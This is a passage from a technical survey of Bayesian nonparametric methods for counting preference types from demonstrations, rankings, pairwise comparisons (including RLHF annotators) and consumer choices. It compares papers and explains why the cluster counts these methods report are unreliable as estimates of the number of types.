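Soft value iteration removes the kinks in $Q^*$ by replacing the maximum in the Bellman equation with a smooth version:

$$V(s) = \frac{1}{\eta} \log \sum_a \exp\{\eta\, Q(s,a)\}, \qquad Q(s,a) = r \cdot \phi(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

The program applies these two equations in turn until the values settle. Let $\psi(s,a)$ be the gradient of $Q(s,a)$ with respect to the reward weights. Differentiating both equations gives

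$$\psi(s,a) = \phi(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\sum_{a'} P(a' \mid s', r, \eta)\, \psi(s',a')\Big].$$

So $\psi$ is again an expected discounted total of each feature, as in Choi and Kim's sampler, except that the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann probabilities instead of acting optimally. The gradient of the log-likelihood has the same form as theirs, but it exists for every reward. A program can either solve the equation for $\psi$ after the values have converged or use automatic differentiation through each repetition. Katupilla and Lakshminath use 100 repetitions with a discount factor of 0.95, which leaves about 0.6% of the starting error ($0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$). The smooth maximum changes the behavioral model slightly. With four actions and $\eta = 5$, it can exceed the true maximum by up to 0.28 reward units at each step.

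The fit is faster mainly because all the demonstrators share the same reward draws. With $T = 20$ and five draws per type, each gradient step takes 100 planner calls, whether there are 50 demonstrators or 5,000. If 500 steps are enough, the fit takes 50,000 calls, or just over eight minutes at 10 milliseconds each, not counting the extra time to compute gradients. The equivalent time for 10,000 sweeps of Algorithm 8 with 100 demonstrators was more than nine hours.

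### Choosing the truncation level

The first $T$ sticks leave some of the population unassigned. Each step leaves an average fraction $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ of the remaining stick, and the steps are independent, so the expected leftover share is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{k=1}^{T}(1-v_k)\Big] = \Big(\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\Big)^T.$$

For $\alpha = 1$ and $T = 10$, this is about 0.1%, which is negligible in most studies. For $\alpha = 5$ and $T = 20$, it is 2.6%, so in a study of 50 drivers, under the prior, an expected 1.3 of them have a type beyond the first 20. Reducing this to 0.1% at $\alpha = 5$ requires $T = 38$. If $\alpha$ has a prior, the calculation should use a value near the top of $\alpha$'s plausible range.

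Blei and Jordan truncate only the approximation and leave the prior with infinitely many types. But the updates are the same as for a model with exactly $T$ types, so too small a $T$ can still force unlike demonstrators into the same type. A larger $T$ takes more computation, but the fit need not use every type. With $T = 20$, their fit to 100 simulated points used five components, and with $T = 150$, a fit to 5,000 news photographs used 79. If a fit uses nearly all the available types, the analyst should increase $T$ and run it again.

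### Local optima

Each update raises the bound or leaves it unchanged, but the algorithm can stop at a local optimum. It has particular trouble opening a new type. An unused type's reward distribution is $G_0$, and the label update averages the log-likelihood over this distribution. Rewards that fit the data poorly lower that average much more than they would lower an average of the likelihood itself.

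If a driver in the two-lane example kept left in 8 of 10 choices and $G_0$ gives the reward difference a standard deviation of 2, the log of the average likelihood is −6.2 and the average log-likelihood is −10.7. Using the average log-likelihood therefore gives an unused type about 85 times less weight for this driver than exact averaging would, so a fit that starts with everyone in one type may stay that way.

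As with one-at-a-time samplers, it is better to start with many occupied types and let the surplus ones empty out. Blei and Jordan initialize the fit by adding data points one at a time in random order, repeat the fit several times, and keep the result with the highest bound. For rewards, the starting values for $m_k$ can also come from running single-reward IRL on a random selection of demonstrators.

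### Why the count is not a posterior on the count

Even when the approximation predicts well, we may learn little from it about how many types there are. Blei and Jordan tested predictions on simulated mixtures of normal distributions with 5 to 50 dimensions. In 50 dimensions, the average log probability of new data was −1151.0 for variational inference and −1148.5 for Gibbs sampling, with standard errors of about 15. Variational inference was also faster. On the photographs, it finished in about four hours, enough time for only 16 sweeps of their Gibbs sampler. These comparisons did not measure whether the two methods found the same number of components.

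Variational inference tends to understate uncertainty because the KL divergence heavily penalizes $q$ for covering regions where the posterior is low, and only lightly for missing those where it is high. If two reward weights have a posterior correlation of 0.9, a mean-field fit gives standard deviations only 44% as large as the true ones. Such correlations are common in driving, where preferences for the left lane and for speed may lead to similar behavior.

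Bajgar and colleagues measured overconfidence for a single reward on 100 random grids. The 90% intervals from Chan and van der Schaar's earlier variational method contained the true reward in only 52% of states, even though Bajgar and colleagues had tuned the method's main setting in its favor. MCMC reached 89%, and Bajgar and colleagues' own variational method reached 90%. Their method keeps a joint distribution over the Q-values, while Chan and van der Schaar's uses a single estimate of them. Overconfidence therefore depends heavily on which dependencies the approximation leaves out.

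Dependencies between labels matter most when estimating the number of types. Suppose the exact posterior gives 60% probability to a single type for 20 drivers and 40% to one particular split into two groups of ten. The ten drivers in the second group then either all share the first group's type or all have a different one. A variational family with independent labels cannot represent this dependence, so the fitted approximation puts nearly all its probability on one of the two groupings.

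Drawing labels from $q$ does not solve the problem. If each of the 20 drivers has a 1% probability of belonging to a spare type, 18% of the draws will contain that type, usually with a single member. This 18% is unrelated to the 40% in the exact posterior. The proportion of restarts that end with two types is no better, since it depends on how the analyst chose the starting points. Differences between the final bounds help rank the fits, but they are not log odds, because the gap between the bound and the marginal likelihood can vary from fit to fit.

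### CRP clustering with one reward estimate per type

IRL researchers have mostly used a simpler shortcut that keeps a single best reward for each type and uses the CRP to add new types. This skips the averaging over rewards that normally penalizes an extra type. In the earlier example of two drivers with opposite 8-to-2 records, averaging cut the support for two types from 47:1 to 18:1. The shortcut may therefore keep types that a full Bayesian fit would merge.

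Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2018), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, combine the CRP with EM. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Draw one new reward at random as a candidate type.
2. Solve the MDP for every type, including the candidate, and compute each trajectory's membership probabilities from the CRP weights and the likelihoods.
3. Resample from these probabilities, which eliminates most types that have only a tiny share of any trajectory.
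4. Move each remaining reward one gradient step, instead of running IRL to convergence. The gradient is the difference between the features in the demonstrations and those expected under the current reward. (The paper's pseudocode subtracts this gradient where it should add it.)

On an 8-by-8 grid with three reward functions, the method found the right number of clusters in an average of 7 iterations, compared with 13 for Choi and Kim's sampler. But each reward function had only one trajectory, so the correct clustering put every trajectory in its own cluster. The test did not show whether the method can group trajectories that belong together.

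A driving simulation on a five-lane grid was more informative. It had 25 demonstrations from an aggressive driver who cut in front of other cars and 25 from an evasive driver who stayed away from them. The method reached two clusters in fewer than 20 iterations, whereas EM with the correct number of clusters often put all the demonstrations in one cluster. Rajasekaran and colleagues attribute the difference to the CRP, which keeps proposing new clusters so that the algorithm can escape poor solutions. They used $\alpha = 3$ and found similar results for values up to 10.

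In a more realistic robot simulator, the same two driving styles produced five clusters, with 21, 19, 5, 4 and 1 demonstrations. Rajasekaran and colleagues regard the three small clusters as inconsistent demonstrations, caused by the simple rule that steered the cars, and consider it an advantage that the method set them aside. That may be right for learning rewards, but the method counted five driving styles instead of two and gave no indication of how uncertain that count was.

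### Deep rewards on a shared network

Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the linear reward with a neural network. All types share a base network with five hidden layers of 256 units, which turns the state's features into more useful ones. Each type then has its own linear function of these learned features. Bighashdel and colleagues decided against MCMC because it converges slowly, and against variational inference because of its truncation and its restrictions on the form of the distributions. They proposed two versions of EM instead:

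- **Stochastic EM** computes a trajectory's probability of belonging to each existing type and to one new type with random weights, then draws a single label from those probabilities.
- **Monte Carlo EM** proposes a label from the CRP and accepts it according to the ratio of likelihoods, much as in Neal's Algorithm 5.

After each label, both versions update the network by a gradient step and delete empty types.

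The stochastic version mishandles types with only one trajectory. It weights each existing type by the number of *other* trajectories in it, which is zero for such a type. Each time the algorithm visits that trajectory, it therefore discards the learned reward and assigns the trajectory to one of the other types or a random new one. The Monte Carlo version avoids this because a rejected proposal leaves the trajectory in its current type.

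The experiments used the 8-by-8 grid from Choi and Kim's paper and two 32-by-32 grids on which rewards depended on nonlinear rules about nearby colored objects. With three true reward functions, both the stochastic EM and Monte Carlo EM versions had a lower expected value difference (EVD) than EM with two, three or four clusters and than Choi and Kim's sampler. The advantage was largest on the nonlinear grids, where much of it must come from the network, since the two older methods assume linear rewards. Stochastic EM was slightly more accurate than Monte Carlo EM and took less time overall, although each iteration took longer.

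A separate test varied the true number of reward functions from one to six. Versions of the network model that fixed the number of types at two or five did worse when the fixed number was wrong, while the adaptive versions were less sensitive to the true number. This is good evidence that inferring the number helps when the aim is to imitate the demonstrators.

Bighashdel and colleagues found that $\alpha$ worked best between 0.5 and 1. Lower values gave too few types and higher values too many, and both raised the EVD. Their test used 48 trajectories from three reward functions. For 48 trajectories, the CRP's prior mean is 2.9 types at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 4.5 at $\alpha = 1$, so the prior mean was already about right at the best values. The range is therefore not a sensible default for a study with a different sample size or number of goals.

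### Maximum entropy with a penalty on spread-out shares

*Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* learns the clusters and rewards in one optimization problem. For each cluster, it looks for the highest-entropy (most spread out) distribution over whole trajectories that matches the average features of that cluster's demonstrations. This makes a trajectory's probability depend on the exponential of its total reward, which avoids the label bias of step-by-step action probabilities. The objective also includes $\sum_k \pi_k \log \pi_k$, the negative entropy of the cluster shares, to discourage using many clusters.

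The concentration parameter does not appear in the final problem, so this penalty serves in place of the CRP prior. It measures how evenly the trajectories are spread across clusters, not how many clusters there are. Two equal clusters incur a penalty of 0.69, while five clusters incur only 0.22 if one has 96% of the trajectories and the others have 1% each. The penalty therefore favors a dominant type even more directly than the CRP does.

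The test used a simulated robot arm that sorted onions by the two techniques seen on the farm, inspecting them one at a time or rolling several at once. The reward had eight features, such as whether a blemished onion was in the bin. The new method had a lower learning error than either EM or Choi and Kim's sampler, and 64 trajectories were enough to make its error very small. The method found two clusters in most runs and one in a few. The table shows how the arm performed with the learned rewards on 24 onions, 12 of them blemished.

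| Source of the reward | Inspecting: blemished onions removed | Inspecting: good onions removed | Rolling: blemished onions removed | Rolling: good onions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's true reward | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Maximum entropy method | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Choi and Kim's sampler | 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| EM | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

The maximum entropy method came closest to the expert, but most of the differences amounted to a single onion. Its inspecting arm sometimes picked up and put down the same onion repeatedly because the learned weight on a feature meant to prevent this was too low.

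### Speed compared with sampling

The table gives the number of planner calls in one pass for 100 demonstrators and four current types, assuming the program stores the Q-values it will reuse.

| Method | Calls for possible new types | Calls for other types | What it reports for each reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCMC, Algorithm 8 with three auxiliary rewards | 300 | 40 | Posterior samples |
| Variational inference, T = 20, one draw per type | none | 20 | Approximate distribution |
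| Rajasekaran and colleagues | 1 | 4 | One estimate |
| Bighashdel and colleagues, stochastic EM | 100 | 4 | One estimate |
| Bighashdel and colleagues, Monte Carlo EM | about 1 | 4 | One estimate |

A pass accomplishes different things in different methods, so the table can't be used to predict total running times. But it shows that the EM methods save little computation per pass when they test a new reward for every demonstrator. Most of their advantage comes from needing fewer passes, since they stop once they find a good solution, without exploring the rest of the posterior.

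This advantage may not matter in small problems. Katupilla and Lakshminath's 500 sweeps on a 100-state grid took 134 seconds, so an analyst could run dozens of chains in an afternoon. In larger problems, the fast methods are most useful for finding starting points for MCMC. An analyst can run one of them 20 times, keep the best few solutions that group people differently, and start a chain from each. If even short chains are too slow, the analyst can still use the fast fits to estimate rewards and find a plausible grouping. The analyst should report how the count varied with the starting point and with $\alpha$, but not treat that variation as probabilities.

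## Fitting the model to rankings and pairwise comparisons

People also reveal what they want by ranking options or choosing between two of them. To fit the mixture to this data, a reward type becomes a set of preferences over the options, and a model of ranking replaces the model of sequential behavior. The rest of the mixture stays the same. There is no MDP to solve, so testing a candidate type takes a little arithmetic instead of a planner call. If each person answers many pairwise questions, the type label should normally belong to the person rather than to each answer. The two choices are equivalent when each person gives a single ranking.

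### Three models of how people rank

The Bradley–Terry model gives each option $i$ a positive score $w_i$. A person prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j}.$$

Suppose a commuter can take the motorway, the coast road or the town streets, with scores $w_i$ of 6, 3 and 1. She prefers the motorway to the coast road with probability 6/(6+3), or 67%. If $w_i = \exp(\eta r_i)$, this is the Boltzmann likelihood for a choice between two rewards, so we again cannot distinguish strong preferences from careful choice.

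The Plackett–Luce model extends this to rankings. The person picks a first choice with probability proportional to its score, removes it, and picks again from the rest. If $\rho_1,\dots,\rho_t$ are the top $t$ of $N$ options,

$$P(\rho) = \prod_{j=1}^{t} \frac{w_{\rho_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i - \sum_{l<j} w_{\rho_l}}.$$

The commuter ranks motorway, coast road, town streets with probability $6/10 \times 3/4 = 45\%$, and gives the reverse order with probability $1/10 \times 3/9 \approx 3\%$.

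The generalized Mallows model has no scores. It has a central ranking and a precision $\theta_j$ for each position. Let $s_j$ be the number of remaining options that the central ranking puts ahead of the person's $j$th choice. Then

$$P(s_j = k) = \frac{e^{-\theta_j k}}{\sum_{l=0}^{N-j} e^{-\theta_j l}}.$$

With the same central order of routes, $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 = 0.5$, the central ranking has probability 41%. The ranking that puts the coast road first and the motorway second skips one option at the first position and none at the second, so its probability is 15%.

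Plackett–Luce scores can represent a slight preference between two options and a strong one between two others. The Mallows precisions can represent people who agree on their first choices but not on their later ones. Multiplying all the Plackett–Luce scores by a constant doesn't change the model's probabilities, so an analyst has to fix their scale. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that even then, the scores are guaranteed to be unique only if the comparisons link all the options, directly or through others. In a mixture, each type's members have to supply those links, which is hard when a type has few members.

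### Mixtures of generalized Mallows models

Meilă and Chen (2012), in *Dirichlet Process Mixtures of Generalized Mallows Models*, showed that the probability of a single top-$t$ ranking under a new cluster has a closed form:

$$P(\rho \mid \text{new cluster}) = \frac{(N-t)!}{N!}.$$

The base distribution makes every central ranking equally likely, so by symmetry all $N!/(N-t)!$ possible lists are equally probable. For a full ranking of the three routes, the probability is 1/6. This avoids the integral that is so difficult with rewards.

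The formula doesn't depend on the prior for the precisions, but the type count still does. If that prior favors high precision, one shared cluster explains two different rankings badly, and the model separates them more readily. There is also no such formula for a group of two or more people, so a sampler still has to keep a central ranking for each cluster. Meilă and Chen's first sampler, Slice-Gibbs, works as follows:

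1. For each person, draw a label by the usual Gibbs update, with $(N-t)!/N!$ in place of the integral for a new cluster.
2. If the label is new, draw the cluster's central ranking and precisions from their posterior given that one ranking. A new cluster therefore starts with parameters suited to its first member, unlike the random candidates in Neal's Algorithm 8.
3. For each cluster, alternate several times between drawing the central ranking, one position at a time, and drawing the precisions by slice sampling, a general method for densities known only up to a constant.

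The second sampler, Beta-Gibbs, averages over the precisions when it assigns people to clusters, using a formula that is exact only for infinitely many options. The approximation is worst for very small clusters whose members disagree, and it makes people too likely to join small clusters. Beta-Gibbs nevertheless reached the true grouping much faster than Slice-Gibbs in four simulations with 5,000 rankings from 10 clusters.

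Meilă and Chen also compared the mixture with two other nonparametric methods on data from three clusters. The mixture predicted new rankings almost as well as the true model. On ratings of jokes, it found between 4 and 9 clusters in ten trials. The precisions were only 0.03 to 0.06, so a cluster's favorite joke was at most about 6% more likely to come first than its second favorite. The unstable count is unsurprising given such weak preferences.

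Their largest data set came from the Irish college admissions system, where 53,757 applicants in 2000 each ranked up to 10 of 533 degree courses. One typical run gave 177 clusters, but 114 had a single member and only 27 held at least 1% of the applicants. Across four runs, the number of clusters above 1% ranged from 23 to 27. The largest clusters had clear themes, such as business in Dublin and computer science outside Dublin. The average precision fell from the first position to the tenth, so applicants in the same cluster agreed more about their top choices than about their later ones.

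Meilă and Chen set $\alpha = 100$ to obtain fine-grained clusters. At that value, the CRP's prior mean for this many applicants is about 629 clusters. Fitting the model to the data gave far fewer, but the 114 single-member clusters may be largely due to this setting and to the approximation's bias toward small clusters.

### Plackett–Luce with an unlimited set of options

Caron, Teh and Murphy (2014), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Plackett-Luce Models for the Analysis of Preferences*, analyzed the same applications with a different model. The Irish authorities often added courses after publishing the first list, so Caron and colleagues allowed for infinitely many options. They gave the scores a gamma process prior, under which infinitely many scores are positive but their total is finite. The model can therefore reserve some probability for courses that nobody has listed yet.

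The Plackett–Luce denominator makes the scores awkward to sample directly. Caron and colleagues avoid it by treating a ranking as a race. Each option arrives after an exponentially distributed time with a rate equal to its score, and the order of arrival has exactly the Plackett–Luce probabilities. In the commuter's race, the motorway arrives first with probability 6/10. For a single group of people, the Gibbs sampler adds the unobserved waiting times between arrivals and repeats three draws:

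1. For each position in each list, draw the waiting time from an exponential distribution whose rate is the total score of the options not yet listed.
2. For each listed option $i$, draw its score from a gamma distribution with shape $m_i$ and rate $\tau + T_i$. Here $m_i$ is the number of lists that include it, $T_i$ is the total time it spent waiting across all lists, and $\tau$ is a constant from the prior.
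3. Draw one combined score for all the options that nobody listed, also from a gamma distribution.

An option's score rises if many people list it, and rises further if they list it early, because it then spends less time waiting to be chosen. Every draw comes from a standard distribution, so the sampler never rejects a proposal.

If each cluster in a model with several types drew its own infinite set of options independently, no two clusters would have an option in common. Any two applicants who had listed the same course would have to share a cluster, and nearly everyone would end up in a single cluster. Caron and colleagues solve this by linking every cluster to a common set of scores, with one parameter controlling how closely the clusters follow those scores.

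The fitted model had around 35 clusters. In the grouping that Caron and colleagues chose to report, 25 clusters had between 1,225 and 3,325 members, one had 47, and the rest had ten or fewer. Most of the large clusters had a subject, a location or both in common, such as medicine, law, Cork, or computer science in Dublin.

| | Mallows mixture | Plackett–Luce mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration parameter | fixed at 100 | inferred, between 2 and 5 |
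| Clusters in total | 177 in one run | about 35 |
| Clusters with at least 1% of applicants | 23 to 27 | 25 |

The two models describe rankings differently and their totals differ by a factor of five, but they find nearly the same number of large clusters. The similar themes make it more likely that both found much the same groups. For these data, concluding that there are about 25 common patterns is much safer than relying on either total.

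Caron and colleagues also tested the common belief in Ireland that applicants choose by prestige. They expected such applicants to list both medicine and law, which have very high entry requirements, but found no cluster with this pattern. This is only moderate evidence against the belief, because an applicant could also care about prestige within a single subject.

### WAND and unreliable rankers

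Some people rank carelessly or know little about the options. A mixture may give them clusters of their own, which look like extra types. Johnson, Henderson and Boys (2018), in *Revealing subgroup structure in ranked data using a Bayesian WAND*, deal with this by adding two features to a DP mixture of Plackett–Luce models. (WAND stands for "weighted adapted nested Dirichlet".)

The model gives each ranker a reliability indicator of either 0 or 1 and raises all the scores to that power. An indicator of 1 leaves the scores unchanged, while 0 turns them all into 1, which makes the ranking purely random. A continuous indicator would let different combinations of scores and reliabilities fit equally well.

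The second is another DP within each group of rankers that lets several options have exactly the same score. The model can then represent people who agree on which options are good but cannot distinguish among those options. The sampler uses a nested version of Neal's Algorithm 8, with one level for rankers and another for options.

In simulations, leaving out the reliability indicator produced several spurious clusters of uninformative rankings. Including it removed them, but Johnson and colleagues warn that the model may find too few types, because it tends to classify a ranker as uninformative instead of creating a new cluster. It could therefore misclassify a person with rare but genuine preferences.

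They applied WAND to two real data sets:

- Thirty-nine psychologists ranked nine areas of psychology by how well they suited their work. The posterior probability was 43% for two groups, 33% for three and 16% for four, with almost none for a single group. With two groups, one put experimental and mathematical psychology first, and the other preferred social, educational and clinical psychology.
- Thirty-four people and news organizations ranked American basketball teams. The model gave 80% probability to two groups. The first consisted mostly of professionals and keen fans, and it separated the 30 teams into about nine levels on average. The second consisted mostly of people who paid less attention, and it had about five levels.

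The basketball groups probably differ more in knowledge than in preferences, since the task was to judge the teams. The reliability indicator identifies people who rank at random, but not people who share the same limited information. *Bayesian Analysis of Rank Data with Covariates and Heterogeneous Rankers* (2016) models the two kinds of difference separately, using one model with a weight for each ranker and another that is a DP mixture and assumes all rankers are equally reliable. If an analyst uses only the second model, differences in reliability will probably affect the estimated number of groups.

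### Why a few pairwise comparisons say little about types

Suppose half of a population gives the options scores $w_1,\dots,w_N$ and the other half has exactly the opposite preferences, with scores $1/w_1,\dots,1/w_N$. If we ask a random person to compare $i$ and $j$, the probability of choosing $i$ is

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{w_i}{w_i+w_j} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{w_j}{w_i+w_j} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

If each person answers one question, these answers look exactly like those of a population with no preferences, no matter how many people are asked. Statisticians call a mixture generically identifiable if such failures occur only for a vanishingly small set of parameter values. This property helps little in practice, because types that are nearly opposite are hard to detect from single answers.

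The evidence for types comes from patterns across one person's answers, as it did with Navarro and colleagues' website visitors. Suppose there are two equally common types, each answering in line with its preference 75% of the time, and all the questions concern the same preference. The table shows how strongly 100 answers favor these two types over a single indifferent type, depending on how many people gave the answers.

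| People | Answers per person | Expected gain in log-likelihood | Corresponding likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.6 | 5 to 1 |
| 20 | 5 | 4.6 | 96 to 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 7.3 | about 1,450 to 1 |

These figures assume that the analyst already knows what the two types prefer. With unknown scores, the evidence would be weaker.

Ranking three options at once also helps. If one type has scores of 4, 2 and 1 for options A, B and C, and the other has the reverse, every pair still splits evenly. But the full rankings ABC and CBA each occur 21% of the time, compared with 17% if nobody had a preference. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports a similar argument by Chidambaram and colleagues, who recommend asking for comparisons of three options because pairs are not always enough to separate hidden groups. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026)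 describes another difficulty with making people choose one of two options. Disagreement may reflect lasting differences between people, or it may come from people who would have picked neither option if allowed.

With enough answers per person, a DP mixture can work well. In *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data*, Zuccato, Vinciotti and Vitelli (2026) simulated 100 people in three groups, with preferences over 30 items. Each person answered about 30 of the 435 possible pairwise questions. For each person, the sampler kept a full ranking consistent with those answers and updated it along with the clusters. The estimated grouping had three clusters in 26 of 30 data sets, and in 28 of 30 when people instead listed their top eight or so items. Even when it had three clusters, some people with sparse answers were put in the wrong group. The average adjusted Rand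 index (ARI) was 0.79 for pairwise answers and 0.85 for top lists.

Zuccato and colleagues used a concentration parameter of 0.025, which gives a prior mean of only 1.1 clusters, so finding three is good evidence that the data contained them. But the low setting also suppresses extra clusters, so the success rate may not hold at larger values. They also analyzed film ratings from 206 people with an even lower value, 0.007, and found two clusters with a posterior probability of about 98%. The model predicted held-out preferences with an average probability of 68%, the same as a mixture fixed at two clusters.

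### Annotators of language-model responses

Pairwise comparisons are also the usual data for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training language models. Annotators compare two responses to a prompt, and a reward model learns to score responses, usually with a Bradley–Terry likelihood. The standard version fits one reward model to everyone. Much recent work groups the annotators instead, but no published work appears to have put a DP prior on them. The number of groups normally comes from the researcher:

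- *MiCRo* (2025) uses a mixture of $K$ Bradley–Terry models with $K$ set in advance. The hidden label belongs to each comparison, so $K$ is not a number of kinds of people.
- *The Sign Estimator* (2025) includes an EM method that assigns each user to one of $K$ clusters, and repeats it for several values of $K$.
- Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, assume that the analyst already knows each annotator's group. They found that an earlier method with a separate reward model for each group served a minority poorly when it made up less than about 20% of the population. Their remedy is to learn some features from everyone's data and only the weights on those features from each group.
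- Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, divided 21 annotators of text summaries into two groups. The group models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices correctly, compared with 52.1% for a single model. All three are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so this is very weak evidence for two types.

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, are a partial exception because they used the data to choose the number of groups. They tried two to six clusters and kept the number with the best silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are. This gave three clusters, the true number of groups among their 60 simulated raters, but the ARI was only 0.44. Using separate reward models instead of a single one raised accuracy from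 46.9% to 67.9%, but the gain looks larger than it should because the single model did worse than guessing.

Robotics researchers also group users. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) describes a method that learns the groups and their rewards together when data is scarce. The paper tests the method with different numbers of groups on 30 users who each gave 50 answers.

Other methods do not estimate the number of groups. *PEBS* (2026) gives each rater an individual adjustment and pulls it toward the average, and *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) trains a model to infer a new person's reward from a few of their choices. These methods are sensible for predicting individual preferences, since people may differ by degree.

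To fit a DP mixture of annotators, an analyst needs to know who made each comparison. *MixDPO* (2026) points out that a widely used data set from the AI company Anthropic relied on about 115 annotators but does not record this. An analyst using it can assign types only to single comparisons, which carry the least evidence about types. Two newer data sets, PRISM and Community Alignment, recruited annotators broadly and collected information about them.

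Computation is a smaller obstacle. If the reward is linear in fixed features of the responses, the likelihood is that of a logistic regression, and Neal's samplers can run without a planner. But Gopinadh and colleagues' reward model had 768 inputs, and their raters made about 16 comparisons each. With so few comparisons for so many features, the base distribution would determine most of a new type's reward, and candidates drawn from it at random would rarely fit any rater's answers. An analyst who wants to count types of annotators should first reduce the features to a few, such as length, formality and level of detail, and ask each person enough questions about each one.

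## Fitting the model to repeated choices in economics and marketing

Economists and marketing researchers also infer preferences from choices, usually from each person's repeated purchases or survey answers. Some use the DP to find groups of consumers with the same preferences. Others use it to estimate how preferences vary across a population, without assuming that there are groups. Both models produce clusters, but only the clusters in the first are types in the sense used so far.

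### Random tastes and the normal distribution

The usual model is the random-coefficients logit, also known as the mixed logit. Person $i$ has their own vector of taste weights $r_i$, with one weight for each attribute, such as price or travel time. If $x_{itj}$ lists the attributes of option $j$ on occasion $t$, the person chooses that option with probability

$$P(y_{it} = j \mid r_i) = \frac{\exp(r_i \cdot x_{itj})}{\sum_l \exp(r_i \cdot x_{itl})}.$$

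This is the Boltzmann likelihood with $\eta = 1$ and no future rewards. The analyst also has to specify how the weights vary across people, and most assume a normal distribution.

A normal distribution is symmetric with a single peak, so it can misrepresent what people want. Krueger, Rashidi and Vij (2019) tested this with simulated consumers in *Semi-Parametric Hierarchical Bayes Estimates of New Yorkers' Willingness to Pay*. In one test, each taste weight followed almost exactly the right half of a standard normal curve, with most people just above zero and a tail toward 3. Only about 1% of people have a negative weight under this distribution. A normal distribution with the same mean (0.80) and standard deviation (0.60) gives 9% of people a negative weight, which would imply that they prefer to pay more if the attribute were a discount.

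### Two places to put the Dirichlet process

The DP can replace the normal distribution in two ways. Placed directly on the taste weights, it gives

$$r_i \mid G \sim G, \qquad G \sim \mathrm{DP}(\alpha, G_0).$$

This is the mixture of reward types from earlier sections, in which everyone in a cluster has exactly the same weights.

The alternative is to place the DP on the means and covariances of normal components:

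$$r_i \mid c_i \sim \mathcal{N}(m_{c_i}, S_{c_i}), \qquad (m_k, S_k) \sim G_0, \qquad c \sim \mathrm{CRP}(\alpha).$$

Each person now has their own weights, and no two people match exactly. The components add up to a smooth density that can take almost any shape. If every $S_k$ shrinks to zero, the model reduces to the one with exact types.

Rossi (2014) advocates mixtures of normals for this purpose, with either a large fixed number of components or an infinite number limited only by the sample size. The documentation for his bayesm software, *MCMC Algorithm for Hierarchical Multinomial Logit with Dirichlet Process Prior Heterogeneity*, describes the DP as allowing as many normal components as there are people in the panel. An analyst who accepts that many components is clearly not using them to count types of people.

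### A skewed taste with no groups

The half-normal tastes above show why the components need not be types. The simulated population has one peak and no gaps, so it has no natural dividing point. Krueger and colleagues fitted a mixture of two normals and a DP mixture of normals, and both fits appeared to show two clusters, one at the peak and one in the tail. A single normal is symmetric and cannot fit a skewed distribution, so the model adds a wide component to cover the tail. *Assessing Heterogeneity in Discrete Choice Models Using a Dirichlet Process Prior* (Kim, Menzefricke and Feinberg, 2004) gives a similar example, in which six normals are needed to approximate a skewed distribution with a single peak.

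Using exact types does not avoid the problem, as Navarro and colleagues found with website visitors who differed only in degree. With exact types, even a symmetric distribution of tastes can produce more than one cluster.

### Exact types in detergent purchases

Kim and colleagues placed the DP directly on households' taste weights and tested the model on simulated households from two groups. Each household made 21 purchases, and its weights varied around its group's average. The table shows the most probable number of clusters.

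| Variation within each of the two groups | 150 households | 400 households |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8 | 14 |
| Skewed, with a long tail | 9 | 18 |

After the burn-in, none of the four chains had fewer than five clusters. Kim and colleagues attribute the excess to the difficulty of approximating a non-normal group with normal components. That explanation suits the density model better than their own, in which the components are points. It also does not explain the excess in the first row, where both groups were normal. The extra clusters there probably arose because households in a group had similar but not identical tastes, and the model could represent those differences only by adding clusters.

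To recover the groups, Kim and colleagues fixed the number of clusters at its most probable value and matched the cluster labels across posterior samples. They then assigned each household to its most probable cluster and counted the clusters with at least one household. For both data sets with 400 households, this gave two groups and classified every household correctly. The test was easy, however, with the group centers about 12 within-group standard deviations apart in the normal case.

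They then analyzed 6,682 purchases of four liquid detergent brands by 429 households. The weights covered price, advertising, in-store displays and brand. The most probable number of clusters was 42, with a 90% interval from 35 to 48. The prior on $\alpha$ had a mean of 0.125. With $\alpha$ at that value, the expected number of clusters is 1.8, so the high count came from the purchases, not the prior.

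The second step reduced the 42 clusters to three segments, containing about 57%, 41% and 3% of households. (The printed segment sizes add up to 492 households instead of 429, so these shares are uncertain.) At the average weights, a ten-cent price rise lowers the odds of buying a brand by about 13% in the largest segment and 39% in the next. The smallest segment is also sensitive to price but strongly prefers one brand. These descriptions are useful to a marketing manager, but the segments' weights overlap heavily, and the interval from 35 to 48 does not measure the uncertainty in the number of segments. Kim and colleagues did not fit a rival model, so the study does not show whether 42 exact types predict purchases better than a normal distribution would.

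In *A Dirichlet Process Mixture Model of Discrete Choice* (2018), a model with a Dirichlet process prior on the taste weights predicted motorists' held-out route choices better than a model with a fixed number of classes and better than models with common continuous distributions. Assuming that people of the same type have identical weights can therefore be a good approximation for prediction, whether or not the motorists really fall into groups.

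More recently, *Online Bayesian Inference for a Dirichlet Process Mixture of Binary Logit Models* (Watanabe, Choudhury and Hess, 2026) presented a version for travel data that arrive continuously. The algorithm updates the clusters after each trip and can revise the cluster labels of earlier trips. In simulations, its final results were close to those of MCMC run on all the data at once. Because it clusters trips rather than travelers, the number of clusters is not the number of traveler types.

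### Flexible densities for grocery stores and shared rides

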